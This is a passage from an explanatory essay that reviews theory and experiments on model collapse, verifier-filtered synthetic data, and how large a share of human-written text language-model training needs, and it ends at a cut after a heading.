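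Feng and colleagues found the expected pattern on the eigenvalue task and in news summarization with Meta's Llama 2. Models trained on unfiltered synthetic data were worse than the original generator, but models trained on imperfectly selected data could be better than it. Although Llama 3 is the stronger model, it was a worse verifier than Llama 2 when selecting among Llama 2's summaries. Their theory leaves out real data for simplicity, but they say that adding it always helps. Their real data has accurate labels, so this doesn't settle whether weaker human answers help.

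### How little outside help is enough

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, asked how much outside information a loop needs in order to keep improving. Each round of their procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers every prompt k times, and an error-free checker keeps a correct answer wherever there is one.
2. An outside source, such as human writers, answers the prompts on which the model failed. Only a fraction β of these answers has to be correct, and nobody has to know which ones.
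3. The developer adds both sets to the accumulated training data, giving the outside answers a fixed total weight α, and retrains the model.

They prove that the model's answers become correct with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over the prompts, after

log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, if k is large enough. Suppose only 10 per cent of the outside answers are correct, the target is 95 per cent accuracy and α is 0.05. The formula gives 58 rounds. With 10,000 prompts, the model would need to write about 174 answers to each prompt in every round. That is a lot of computation, but it shows that a source that is wrong nine times out of ten can be enough.

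Amin and colleagues called these requirements "nearly minimal" in their preprint, but dropped the phrase from the abstract when they published the paper at the NeurIPS conference. In their experiments, outside labelling helped more when it was concentrated on the hardest prompts.

Some evidence favours dropping human text. Amin and colleagues say their theory covers ReST-EM, an earlier method that generates and filters its own answers. Unlike its predecessor, ReST-EM does not add human-written data to the generated data, and they list this as one of two changes that improved its performance.

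The theorem, however, requires both α and β to be above zero, so the training data must include some outside answers. Human answers work well for this even when they are worse than the model's on average, because they can still be right on prompts where the model always fails. The theorem is also about reaching one correct answer per prompt and doesn't guarantee variety.

### What happens when the verifier is biased

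*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the verifier is always right. It analyses linear regression, in which the model estimates an unknown vector θ* from noisy data. The verifier has its own estimate of θ*, centred on θ_c, and accepts only synthetic data points that roughly agree with that estimate.

Filtering can improve the estimate in early rounds because it discards data that reflect the first model's random errors. But each round also pulls the estimate towards θ_c. As the amount of synthetic data per round grows, the estimate converges to θ_c, whatever the true value is. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same value. If the verifier has a small bias, the model improves at first and then stalls or gets worse.

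Yi and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their generator started with 500 real images and retrained for 40 rounds on the 10 per cent of its outputs that a verifier rated most realistic. Its FID reached 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without a verifier severely degraded the generator.

This success still depended on real data, because the strong verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, even though they were no longer in the generator's training set. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and the weak ones led to an early plateau or a decline. Yi and colleagues also selected the top 10 per cent separately for each digit, because digits that are easy to generate would otherwise have dominated. That quota protects ten known classes, but nobody could write one for every kind of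 answer that people give to an open-ended prompt.

They then fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarise news articles. They retrained it for 15 rounds on the 12.5 per cent of its summaries that shared the most words with the dataset's reference summaries. Its test score rose, then levelled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting value and did not collapse. The model always wrote its most probable summary, and the test measured only overlap with the references, so the experiment can't show whether variety shrank.

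### Which tasks can do without the anchor

A verifier can replace human demonstrations when it checks answers against something outside the model and any answer that passes is as good as any other. Arithmetic and many programming tasks nearly meet both conditions. A pass-or-fail reward also reduces variety less than a graded one. In the model of Ferbach and colleagues, all passing answers tie, so selection preserves their relative frequencies and only sampling can reduce the variety among them. But if the model never produces a passing answer to a hard prompt, filtering leaves no training data for that prompt, and the developer needs an outside source like the one Amin and colleagues describe.

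Open-ended prompts rarely have such a test. Yi and colleagues themselves doubt that natural language has a single true model for a verifier to aim at, and they consider any single numerical score for open-ended text inherently subjective. A judge that gives graded scores will nearly always rate one good answer slightly above another, and repeated selection makes the model almost certain to produce the higher-rated one.

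A developer could try to avoid this by setting a pass mark. In the retirement example, accepting every answer that scores at least 5 would let all fifteen ideas through, so the watch and the album would no longer compete. But a pass mark would not correct the model's overuse of the watch or restore the twelve ideas that it never suggests. To correct the overuse, the verifier would need data on how often people suggest a watch, and the developer can only get that from human answers.

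## How much human text is enough, in theory?

Published answers range from one human item per round to nearly the whole training set. They differ mainly because researchers assume different things about how the data change between rounds and define collapse differently.

In the accumulate regime, unlike the replace regime described earlier, the developer adds each round's data to the earlier data. Under either regime, the developer can also add newly written human text in every round. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) sorts earlier theory similarly, into training on synthetic data alone, training with continued access to real data, and training on a mixed pool. Some researchers define collapse as variety vanishing, and others as error growing without limit. Under the strictest test, a model has collapsed if its error stops falling as the dataset grows.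 The results below apply to unselected samples, since the last section covered the bounds for selected outputs.

### One outside item per round

The preprint *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) says that one data point from the outside world "may" prevent model collapse, depending on the model and on where the data point comes from. *Physical Review Letters* published the paper in May 2026, with Di Sarra as a fourth author. That month, a King's College London press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), made the stronger claim that a single outside data point could prevent collapse "in all cases". Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported the same.

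They studied exponential families, which are models whose probabilities have the form

f(s | θ) = e^(Σ_a θ_a φ_a(s)) / Z(θ).

Each φ_a(s) measures a feature of the item s, each θ_a sets how heavily the model weights that feature, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This class includes coin flips and the frequency-copying model from the section on rare content.

When such a model trains by maximum likelihood, its average for every feature comes to match the average in the data. The expected average in its next samples therefore equals the current one, as it did for the frequency-copying model. In symbols,

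E[ φ̄_(t+1) | φ̄_t ] = φ̄_t,

where φ̄_t is the average in round t. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. If its range is limited, it drifts at random until it reaches an absorbing state, from which further sampling can't move it. For a yes-or-no trait, the absorbing states are 0 and 100 per cent. In simulations with N yes-or-no variables and M samples a round, absorption took a number of rounds roughly proportional to N × M.

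Jangjoo and colleagues then added m items from a fixed outside distribution q to the model's M samples in every round. These items pull the model's average towards the average of q with a strength proportional to m/M. Random movement from the model's own samples has a variance proportional to 1/M. Doubling M halves both, so their balance depends only on m. Over repeated rounds, one outside item therefore still matters when the number of synthetic items is enormous, though it would not if the model trained only once.

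With outside items, the model keeps fluctuating, and over many rounds its parameters follow the stationary distribution

p_st(θ) ∝ e^(−2m · D(q ‖ θ)),

where D(q ‖ θ) is the KL divergence of the model from the outside distribution. The model spends most of its time where the divergence is small, and a larger m holds it closer to q.

Regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters near preferred values, can also prevent absorption, even with no outside data. But the penalty then determines where the model stays, regardless of what people write. In a model of counts, one such penalty didn't stop the average from falling to zero, but a small amount of outside data did.

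The headlines also omit that the single item is added in every round, so a hundred rounds use a hundred outside items, though these could be repeats of the same one. On whether the theory applies to language models, Foffano notes in *Lost in Retraining*, a news article from Marsili's institute, that it covers a very specific class of models that differ from realistic neural networks. King's College London mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and lists larger networks as future work.

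### What one item does for a rare trait

Preventing absorption is a weak goal, because a trait that never goes permanently extinct can still be missing nearly all the time. The calculation below applies the stationary distribution to a yes-or-no trait. It is derived from Jangjoo and colleagues' formula, but they do not report the result.

Let q be the trait's frequency among people and p its frequency in the model. The model's parameter is θ = log(p/(1 − p)), and up to a constant,

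D(q ‖ θ) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The stationary density in θ is therefore proportional to p^(2mq) · (1 − p)^(2m(1 − q)). Converting it to a density in p brings in a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives

p ~ Beta(2mq, 2m(1 − q)).

The mean of this distribution is q, so the model's frequency is correct when averaged over a long enough time. Variety, measured as the chance that two random answers differ on the trait, averages 2m/(2m + 1) of its human value, or two thirds with one human item a round.

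But suppose 1 per cent of people show the trait. With m = 1, its frequency in the model is below 0.01 per cent about 85 per cent of the time. It is above 10 per cent about 3 per cent of the time, and these rare bursts account for most of its average frequency. The trait is usually almost absent because a new human example arrives only once in a hundred rounds on average, and the next round's samples can easily miss that single copy in the training set.

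More human items per round help, but variety recovers long before the rare trait does:

| Human items per round (m) | Variety, relative to people | Time that a 1% trait spends below 0.01% | Standard deviation of its frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 85% | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 95% | 31% | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 99% | 1% | 1.0 point |
| 200 | 99.8% | almost none | 0.5 points |

To keep the standard deviation at half the trait's frequency, the developer needs about 2/q human items in every round. That is 200 items for a 1 per cent trait, 2,000 for a 0.1 per cent trait, and 2 million for a one-in-a-million trait. The number of human items needed therefore depends on the rarest trait worth keeping. In this model, those items can be a tiny share of the data, since 200 of them work as well among ten million synthetic items as among ten thousand.

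A developer may never reach the long-run state, since variety takes roughly M/(2m + 1) rounds to approach it. With M = 10,000 samples and m = 1 human item per round, that is more than 3,000 rounds. Rare traits can disappear much sooner.

### Keeping the old data

The developer doesn't have to collect new human text every round if the old text stays in the training set. To see how much difference this makes, suppose the model has to estimate only the average of a quantity with variance 1, starting from n human measurements. Its first estimate has an expected squared error of 1/n.

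If each round replaces the data with n samples from the latest model, every round adds 1/n to the expected squared error. After T rounds the error is T/n, which grows without limit as T increases.

If the samples accumulate instead, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The second batch makes up half of the data, so it adds only a quarter as much squared error as it would under replacement. The third adds a ninth, and the total is

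(1/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≤ π²/(6n) ≈ 1.64/n.

However many rounds the developer runs, the expected squared error never exceeds the first model's by more than 64 per cent, even though the human share falls towards zero.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) proves that accumulation keeps the error bounded in linear regression, and Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the result to exponential families. In *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan et al.), mentioned earlier, test loss stayed stable under accumulation.

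The same calculation works for the 1 per cent trait. If a model trained only on about 400 human items, its estimate of the trait's frequency would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, half the true value. With accumulation, about 650 human items, collected once, keep the standard deviation within that limit over any number of rounds. The calculation assumes that the model copies the frequencies in its data and samples without distortion.

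But the synthetic batches don't help here. After a hundred rounds the dataset is a hundred times larger, and the model is slightly worse than one trained on the first batch alone. If all the data had been human, the squared error would have been a hundredth of the first model's. So accumulation prevents collapse if collapse means unlimited error, but not if it means failing to improve with more data.

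A developer can also limit the error without any human text after the first round by increasing the number of synthetic samples each round, although Xie and Hu call collapse inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* covers this method in the replace regime. If the number of samples doubles every round, the expected squared error in the averaging example never exceeds 2/n. Slower growth can also work, but the sample size must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds, and faster still if the training procedure has a substantial bias. With doubling, the twentieth synthetic batch is about a million times the size of the original dataset, so this method saves human text but requires far more computing.

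### Accumulation is not always safe

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied accumulation for a much wider class of models that train by maximum likelihood. Each round adds n samples from the latest model, so after T rounds the human share is about 1/T. They proved that the KL divergence of the model from the truth stays below

C · log(4d/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the number of parameters and C is a constant that depends on the type of model. The bound holds as long as n grows in line with a power of the logarithm of T. A developer who plans a thousand times as many rounds therefore needs somewhat more data per round, but nothing like a thousand times more.

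Their theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- Every model in the class can produce the same set of outputs.
- A small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the probabilities.
- The data contain enough information to determine every parameter.

Barzilai and Shamir also constructed examples where accumulation fails. In one, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The first model learns it almost perfectly but has a very small chance of producing a number between 2 and 3. When the model generates n samples, there is a fixed chance, however large n is, that at least one falls in this range. The model class also contains distributions with an extremely narrow spike there, and a spike exactly on the stray number gives the data a far higher likelihood. The next model therefore has that spike and is far from the true distribution, even though the training set still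 contains all the human data.

In another example, the same model class fails for every n, after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as log log n. Barzilai and Shamir call these examples artificial and doubt that such a failure could happen without abrupt jumps in the probabilities. Still, the examples show that keeping the original data does not always prevent collapse.

Even where the positive theorem applies, its bound allows a model to lose items much rarer than one in n. If a model cuts an item's frequency to a tenth and rescales the rest, the KL divergence rises by only about 1.4 times the item's original frequency, so the bound limits such losses only for more common items.

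### Why other results ask for a large share

The errors considered so far are random, and a fixed number of human items is enough to keep the model near the human distribution. But the developer may also sample at a low temperature, which moves the model towards common answers in every round. A larger sample doesn't weaken this effect, so a fixed number of human items can't offset it.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, describe such a loop with an equation. In every round, the developer adds new human text and new samples from the model to a growing dataset. For a yes-or-no trait with human share h, the long-run frequency p satisfies

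p = h·q + (1 − h) · τ(p),

where τ(p) is the trait's frequency after the temperature adjustment. Suppose people show the trait 1 per cent of the time and the developer samples at temperature 0.7. If the trait starts out rare, a human share of 10 per cent keeps it at about 0.1 per cent, a share of 50 per cent at 0.5 per cent, and a share of 90 per cent at 0.9 per cent. Here the share matters, and the number of human items doesn't appear in the equation at all.

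Much of the gap between "one data point" and "most of the data" comes from the difference between the number of human items and their share of the training data. The number determines how well the human text protects against random loss, while the share determines how well it counters a consistent push from temperature, selection or biased training. A real training loop probably needs enough of both.

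The main theorem in *Preventing Model Collapse* is much more demanding, but it gives only a sufficient amount, which may be more than necessary. It measures the gap between two distributions with the Fisher-Rao distance. An earlier analysis used ordinary straight-line distance, which makes distributions over many outcomes look closer than they are. For example, if two distributions are each uniform over a different half of 10,000 outcomes, they don't overlap at all, but the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02. Their Fisher-Rao distance is the largest possible, however many outcomes there are.

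Under the new distance, the ratio of human to synthetic data that the theorem requires grows rapidly as the rarest human outcome gets rarer. At temperature 1 and with no training error, the theorem requires at least 2/δ² human items per synthetic item, where δ is the frequency of the rarest outcome. If that frequency is 1 per cent, the ratio must be at least 20,000 to one.

The equation shows that this is far more than necessary. At temperature 1, τ(p) equals p, so the only solution is p = q for any human share above zero. Marchi and colleagues conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, but they prove only that a very large amount is enough, and a much smaller amount could be enough too.

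### Stable, optimal and still improving

Other well-known results address different questions. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on Their Own Data*, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) asked when a generator stays close to the true data distribution if every round mixes real data with samples from the latest model. Barzilai and Shamir describe this as an analysis in which synthetic data don't accumulate and most of the data in every round are real. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites it among studies showing that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and how the sample size changes. The real-data majority is again a condition of the guarantee, and a loop with less real data might also be stable.

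He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Golden Ratio Weighting Prevents Model Collapse*, looked for the best balance between new human data and synthetic data. The averaging example shows where the golden ratio comes from. Suppose each round has n new human measurements and n samples from the latest model, and the developer gives weight w to the human batch and 1 − w to the synthetic one. In the long run, the expected squared error V satisfies

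V = (1 − w)² · (V + 1/n) + w²/n.

V is smallest when w² + w = 1, so the best weight is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The error is then 0.618/n, lower than the 1/n from a single human batch. The synthetic data help because the latest model carries information from earlier human batches. A developer who kept all those batches would get an even lower error.

A weight of 62 per cent for the human batch gives the best accuracy, but much smaller weights also keep the error bounded. The best weight also depends on the batch sizes. With ten synthetic items for every human item, the same calculation gives 27 per cent, about three times the human batch's share of the items. The result suggests that a developer may want to count each human item more heavily when human text is scarce, not that 62 per cent of the training text should be human.

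*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg et al., 2025) studies the same question in linear regression with more parameters than data points. For models that fit their training data exactly, the best weight on human data was the same golden-ratio weight. For a common regularised method, it was at least one half in the cases analysed.

Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, used the most demanding test. They mixed real data with synthetic data from a fixed distribution that differs from the real one, and trained once, without a loop. Even a small amount of synthetic data can then do significant harm. In the averaging example, suppose 1 per cent of the data come from a source whose average is off by one standard deviation. With N items, the expected squared error is about

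1/N + 0.01².

More data shrink the first term but not the second, which equals the error from 10,000 clean measurements. Beyond that point, the developer gains little from a larger dataset with the same mix. By this test, only a 100 per cent human share is safe. But an error floor this low may be acceptable, and it does not show whether the model gets worse from one round to the next.

### When models train on each other

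A model can train on plenty of human text and still pick up errors from another model's output. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) drew models and human data sources as points, with an arrow wherever a model trains on human data or another model's output. They say a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

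Under these assumptions, the pattern of which models learn from which sources alone determines which models collapse. Any group of models that keep retraining but receive no information, even indirectly, from human data or another fixed source will collapse, and so will every model that learns from the group. In one example, three models train only on each other, and a fourth trains on human data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth collapses at any human share below 100 per cent.

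The problem is less urgent than the word "collapse" suggests. Suppose the unanchored model's squared error grows by 1/n per round, as in the replace regime, and its output makes up 1 per cent of the fourth model's data. Only 1/10,000 of that error reaches the fourth model, because the 1 per cent share is squared. The added error would take about 10,000 rounds to equal the error from training on only n human items.

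Under this condition, a model that trains entirely on synthetic text can still remain stable if the text comes from models with their own anchors. A frozen model also counts as a fixed source, although it can only pass on what it learned before it was frozen. If every developer kept a fixed share of human text in each round, there would be no unanchored group.

The table sets out the results together.

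| Result | Regime | What counts as collapse | Human data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jangjoo and colleagues | Replace, with outside items every round | Variety vanishes for good | One item a round can be enough |
| *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* | Replace, with growing samples | Error grows without limit | None after the first round |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues; Kazdan and colleagues | Accumulate | Error grows without limit | The original data |
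| Barzilai and Shamir | Accumulate | The model moves far from the truth | The original data, if the assumptions hold |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Mix of real data and the latest outputs | The model moves away from the truth | A majority suffices |
| He, Xu and Cheng | New human data and the latest outputs | Error grows without limit | Best weight 62%, with equal batches |
| Garg and colleagues | The same, with more parameters than data | Error grows without limit | Best weight 62%, or at least half with regularisation |
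| Marchi and colleagues | Accumulate, with new human data every round | The model fails to settle near a stable mix | A ratio that rises steeply with rarity suffices |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | One mixture, no loop | Error stops falling as data grow | All of it |
| Wu and colleagues | Several models, each replacing its data | Error grows without limit relative to natural data | A link to a fixed source, and none to an unanchored group |

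### Which assumptions fail for language models

None of these numbers transfers directly to a language model. Many of the proofs require the data to determine every parameter, whereas a large network can usually change its parameters in many ways without changing its output. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large networks operate in a very different regime from the one they analysed. Barzilai and Shamir are more optimistic and argue that neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. Their argument is strongest for the assumption about outputs, because language models give every string some probability. It is less clear how an over-parametrised network would meet the requirement that the data determine every parameter.

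Most of the theory also assumes that the developer samples without distortion and fits each new model exactly. In practice, developers select outputs and lower the temperature, so results based on random error alone are probably too optimistic. Fine-tuning from a pre-trained model may have the opposite effect, for the reason given earlier.

The largest gap may be in what counts as one human item. In the simple models, every item comes from the same distribution, so each one helps correct the whole model. A language model has a different distribution for every prompt. If the answers to one prompt didn't help with any other, holding a 1 per cent trait steady would take about 200 human answers per prompt in every round, or 2 million per round for 10,000 prompts. A model that generalises well would need far fewer, but the theory gives no way to calculate how many.

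## What have experiments with mixed data found?

Researchers can't work out from the theory how much human text a language model needs, but they have also trained models on mixtures with different shares of human text and compared the results. In most of these experiments they trained each model only once, so the results show how useful a mixture is for training the next model but provide little evidence about many rounds of a self-consuming loop.

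The best share of human-written data in these experiments ranges from zero to more than 95 per cent, partly because the researchers score the trained model in different ways.

### How the yardstick affects the result

One common measure is loss on held-out human text. It has the same form as the SFT loss, so it is lowest for a model that answers exactly as people do. In the retirement example, that model's answers would have an average judge score of only 6. The model that averages 7.5 would have infinite loss because it gives twelve of the ideas zero probability.

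Training only on human text doesn't always bring a model closest to the human distribution. When human text is limited, adding synthetic text can bring the model closer.

The other common way to score answers is to have a language model judge them, but such judges tend to favour answers that look like a model's. The bias is clearest for length. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the raw results favour longer answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 therefore reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both models' answers were the same length. This doesn't correct for other habits that the judge and the model may share.

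Accuracy on questions with a known answer avoids most of both biases, but it can't measure performance on open-ended prompts.

### Pretraining works best with a mixture

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text came from an unfiltered web crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English; web pages rewritten as questions and answers; and textbook chapters written from keywords. They measured the models' loss on held-out text, mostly from the Pile, a collection of text from many sources.

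Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained only on the original pages, and models trained only on textbooks did notably worse. Mixtures did better. Models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets.

In a finer search with models of up to 1 billion parameters, the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was about 30 per cent at every scale. The search tested no shares between 20 and 50 per cent, so this figure is presumably an interpolation. In the main experiments, shares of 33 and 67 per cent gave similar losses for both kinds of rewritten text.

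A year later, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reported almost the same number using a different method. It counted the computation needed to write the synthetic text as part of the training budget, which Kang and colleagues had left out. Its rewrites came from FinePhrase, a dataset that accompanies *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) provides a third set of results, from models trained on a trillion tokens.

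| Study | Synthetic text | Yardstick | Best synthetic share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kang and colleagues | Wikipedia-style rewrites | Loss on human text | About 30% |
| Kang and colleagues | Question-and-answer rewrites | Loss on human text | About 50% at small scales, falling towards 30% |
| Kang and colleagues | Textbook chapters | Loss on human text | Often under 5% at small scales, rising with scale |
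| *Continually self-improving AI* | Synthetic documents, 3-billion-parameter model | Several benchmarks | About 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | The same, 6-billion-parameter model | Several benchmarks | About 25%, the highest share tested |
| Roberts and colleagues | Rewrites as tutorials, tables, FAQs and maths lessons | Loss on human text | Under 10% at the smallest budget, 32% at the largest |
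| Roberts and colleagues | The same | Loss on correct answers to general questions | Levels off at 77% |
| Roberts and colleagues | The same | Loss on correct maths and code answers | 100% |

The last three rows describe the same training data and the same models. A developer who measures loss on general web text would keep about two thirds human text, while one who measures maths would keep none. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to the rewriting model's earlier training on better maths and code than the web pages contained, which meant its rewrites passed on knowledge that the human text lacked. *Continually self-improving AI* similarly reports that its best models trained on mixtures, but notes that pure synthetic data usually trains a model more efficiently in distillation research, where one model learns from another's output.

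Even the 32 per cent figure depends partly on code. At the largest budget, a 22-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture had an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte over 16 sources, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained on web text alone. A third of that gain came from one source, a collection of code in 100 programming languages. The gain was only about 0.01 on the Wikipedia sources, and the model trained on the mixture did very slightly worse on two sets of ordinary web pages.

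I think the most relevant result for weaker human answers is that training on original web pages together with their rewrites gave better models than training on the rewrites alone. An unfiltered web crawl is weak text by most standards, and a judge rating one document at a time would presumably prefer most of the cleaned-up rewrites. The models were compared by their loss on human text, so a judge of answer quality might not have found the same advantage. But similarity to the test text doesn't fully explain the result, because the web crawl alone was closest to the test sets in word frequency and still produced worse models than the mixtures.

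Kang and colleagues also projected the loss each mixture would reach with unlimited data and model size. The projected loss was lower for mixtures than for web text alone, which they take as evidence against the prediction in *Strong Model Collapse* that any share of synthetic data eventually limits progress. The test is inexact because that theory measures error on the distribution the real training data come from, while these models were tested on text from other sources. Kang and colleagues also say that textbook-style data did show patterns that collapse theory predicts.

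### When the human text runs out

In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues came closer to self-training. Each model had only 5 billion tokens of human text, and the rewriting model was the same size and had trained on the same text. To teach it the format, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, so it may have picked up a little outside knowledge from them.

The best share of rewritten text for a 3-billion-parameter model was 13 per cent when the training budget equalled three passes over the human text, and 71 per cent when it equalled 24 passes. Models trained only on the human text began to overfit after three passes, and the best mixtures beat the best human-only run at every model size.

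This is good evidence that a model can learn from its own kind of output, because the test measured loss on human text, which if anything favors human data. But the rewrites were compared with repeated training on old human text, not with training on new human text. Every rewrite also started from a human document, which kept human content in the process. A loop in which a model answers prompts from its own knowledge has no such source. The experiment covered only one round of rewriting, so it can't show whether a second round would still help.

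### A small human share in fine-tuning

The best-known fine-tuning result is that the last few per cent of human data matter most. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) used eight datasets for checking claims against a text or answering questions about one. For each human example, they had GPT-3.5 write a synthetic one from the same text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of constant size, replacing more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones.

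Replacing up to 90 per cent of the human examples usually made little difference, but replacing the last 10 per cent caused a large drop in performance. Among models trained on 5,000 examples, those with 125 human examples (2.5 per cent) were reliably better than those with none.

They also estimated how many synthetic examples would match the benefit of 200 human ones. For WANLI, one of the claim-checking datasets, the estimate was about 17,000, so a human example would be worth buying at up to roughly 85 times the price of a synthetic one. The estimates vary a lot, with a median of 237 for FEVER, another claim-checking dataset, and nearly 37,000 for questions about fairy tales.

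The synthetic examples were at least as varied as the human ones. In the claim-checking datasets they contained fewer duplicates, and Ashok and May conclude that diversity alone is a poor measure of data quality. They also found that people mostly asked about the beginning of a text, while GPT-3.5's questions covered more varied parts, were longer and copied more of the text's wording.

All the tests came from the human-made part of each dataset, so a model that learned these habits would have an advantage. Ashok and May checked for this by training on some claim-checking datasets and testing on another. Accuracy still fell as the synthetic share rose, so human data did more than teach these habits. But accuracy fell steadily, and a small human share no longer had a disproportionate effect. I therefore read the 2.5 per cent result as evidence that a few human examples can teach a model the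 conventions of a particular task. It doesn't show that a few per cent of human text protects everything else the model knows.

The "purely synthetic" training sets also had some human input. Each request to GPT-3.5 included three random examples from the human training set. WANLI itself began as GPT-3 text that crowd workers revised and labelled.

A later study, *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found no sudden drop in performance. The researchers fine-tuned models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, and ROCStories, a set of very short stories. They kept each training set at about 20,000 examples and varied the share written by LLMs. Loss on human test text was already higher when that share was 10 per cent, and it rose gradually as the share increased.

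In that design, each generated example replaces a human one, so the higher loss could come from having fewer human examples. Zhu and colleagues therefore also tested adding generated examples to a fixed set of about 2,000 human ones. This helped on the question task, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse when around 80 per cent of the examples were generated. On the story task, the added examples hurt performance.

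The likely reason is that the generated stories were much less like the human ones. Their KL divergence from the human data was between 2.5 and 3.0, compared with about 0.01 for the questions. The generated stories could be more varied than the human stories and still train a worse model, which supports treating variety as distinct from similarity to human writing. However, loss on human text penalises any departure from how people write, so a model trained on the generated stories could score worse even if those stories were better than the human ones. The story result might well reverse with a judge that rates quality.

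### What weak answers cost

The strongest evidence against keeping weaker answers comes from *Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo listed the skills that people need from an assistant, then wrote prompts that each combined two random skills, along with the answers. After supervised fine-tuning on only 4,000 of these examples, Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 43 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 23 per cent for Meta's chat version of the model.

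They then asked what would happen if some writers had been lazy. In a set of 2,000 examples, they replaced a fifth of the answers with either one-paragraph answers or "junk", long answers that were deliberately sloppy and unhelpful. They did this for two versions of the data, one with skills taken from an older dataset called Alpaca and one with skills taken directly from GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

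| Source of skills | Replaced answers | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | None | 31.6% | 2,817 | 7.04 |
| Alpaca | 20% brief | 23.9% | 1,746 | 6.69 |
| Alpaca | 20% junk | 0.8% | 1,104 | 5.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 36.2% | 2,936 | 7.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% brief | 31.6% | 2,336 | 7.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% junk | 24.6% | 2,435 | 6.90 |

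With junk answers, the model's win rate fell by a third in the first version and by 98 per cent in the second. It would have fallen by only a fifth if the model had just given a useless answer one time in five. The brief answers did less damage, and with them the MT-Bench score rose slightly in the second version.

SFT can have this effect because it trains the model to copy every answer equally. The model learns how long and careful an answer should be as well as what it should contain. If a fifth of the answers are short and nothing in the prompts indicates which, the model learns that any answer might stop early.

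Suppose a fifth of the training answers have one paragraph and the rest, the good ones, have six. A model that copied this pattern exactly would average five paragraphs. But it might learn a simpler rule and stop with a probability of 20 per cent after every paragraph. It would then finish all six only 33 per cent of the time and average 3.7 paragraphs. The real model also seems to have generalised in a similar way. In the Alpaca version, its average answer became more than a fifth shorter, a larger drop than exact copying would cause even if the short answers were empty.

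Carelessness may spread through an answer in a similar way. In the training data, a sloppy sentence occurs only in answers that are sloppy throughout, so a model that writes one sloppy sentence is more likely to write another. Human writers also rush some prompts more often than others, and a model can learn to write sloppy answers to those prompts. Kaur and colleagues did not test these explanations.

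A model wrote the junk answers in this experiment, and they were much worse than a typical human demonstration. The experiment therefore shows the harm from tolerating careless writers, which a developer could avoid by checking the answers. It doesn't show the harm from careful answers that score 6 instead of 7.5. Kaur and colleagues came closer to testing that when they took 1,000 Alpaca prompts with answers from the original GPT-4 and replaced those answers with ones from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent, but the MT-Bench score rose only from 6.83 to 6.99. Moderately weaker answers can thus lower one measure a lot and barely affect another.

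All of these scores come from model judges. The rankings generally held when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 as the judge, but that doesn't rule out a preference that language models share. The junk result would probably hold with human raters, who would surely also reject deliberately unhelpful answers. I'm less sure that the result for brief answers would hold, since some people prefer them. On a third benchmark, WildBench, one score may be a mistake, because the two junk-trained models have exactly the same score despite win rates of 0.8 and 24.6 per cent on AlpacaEval.

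### Comparisons at equal size

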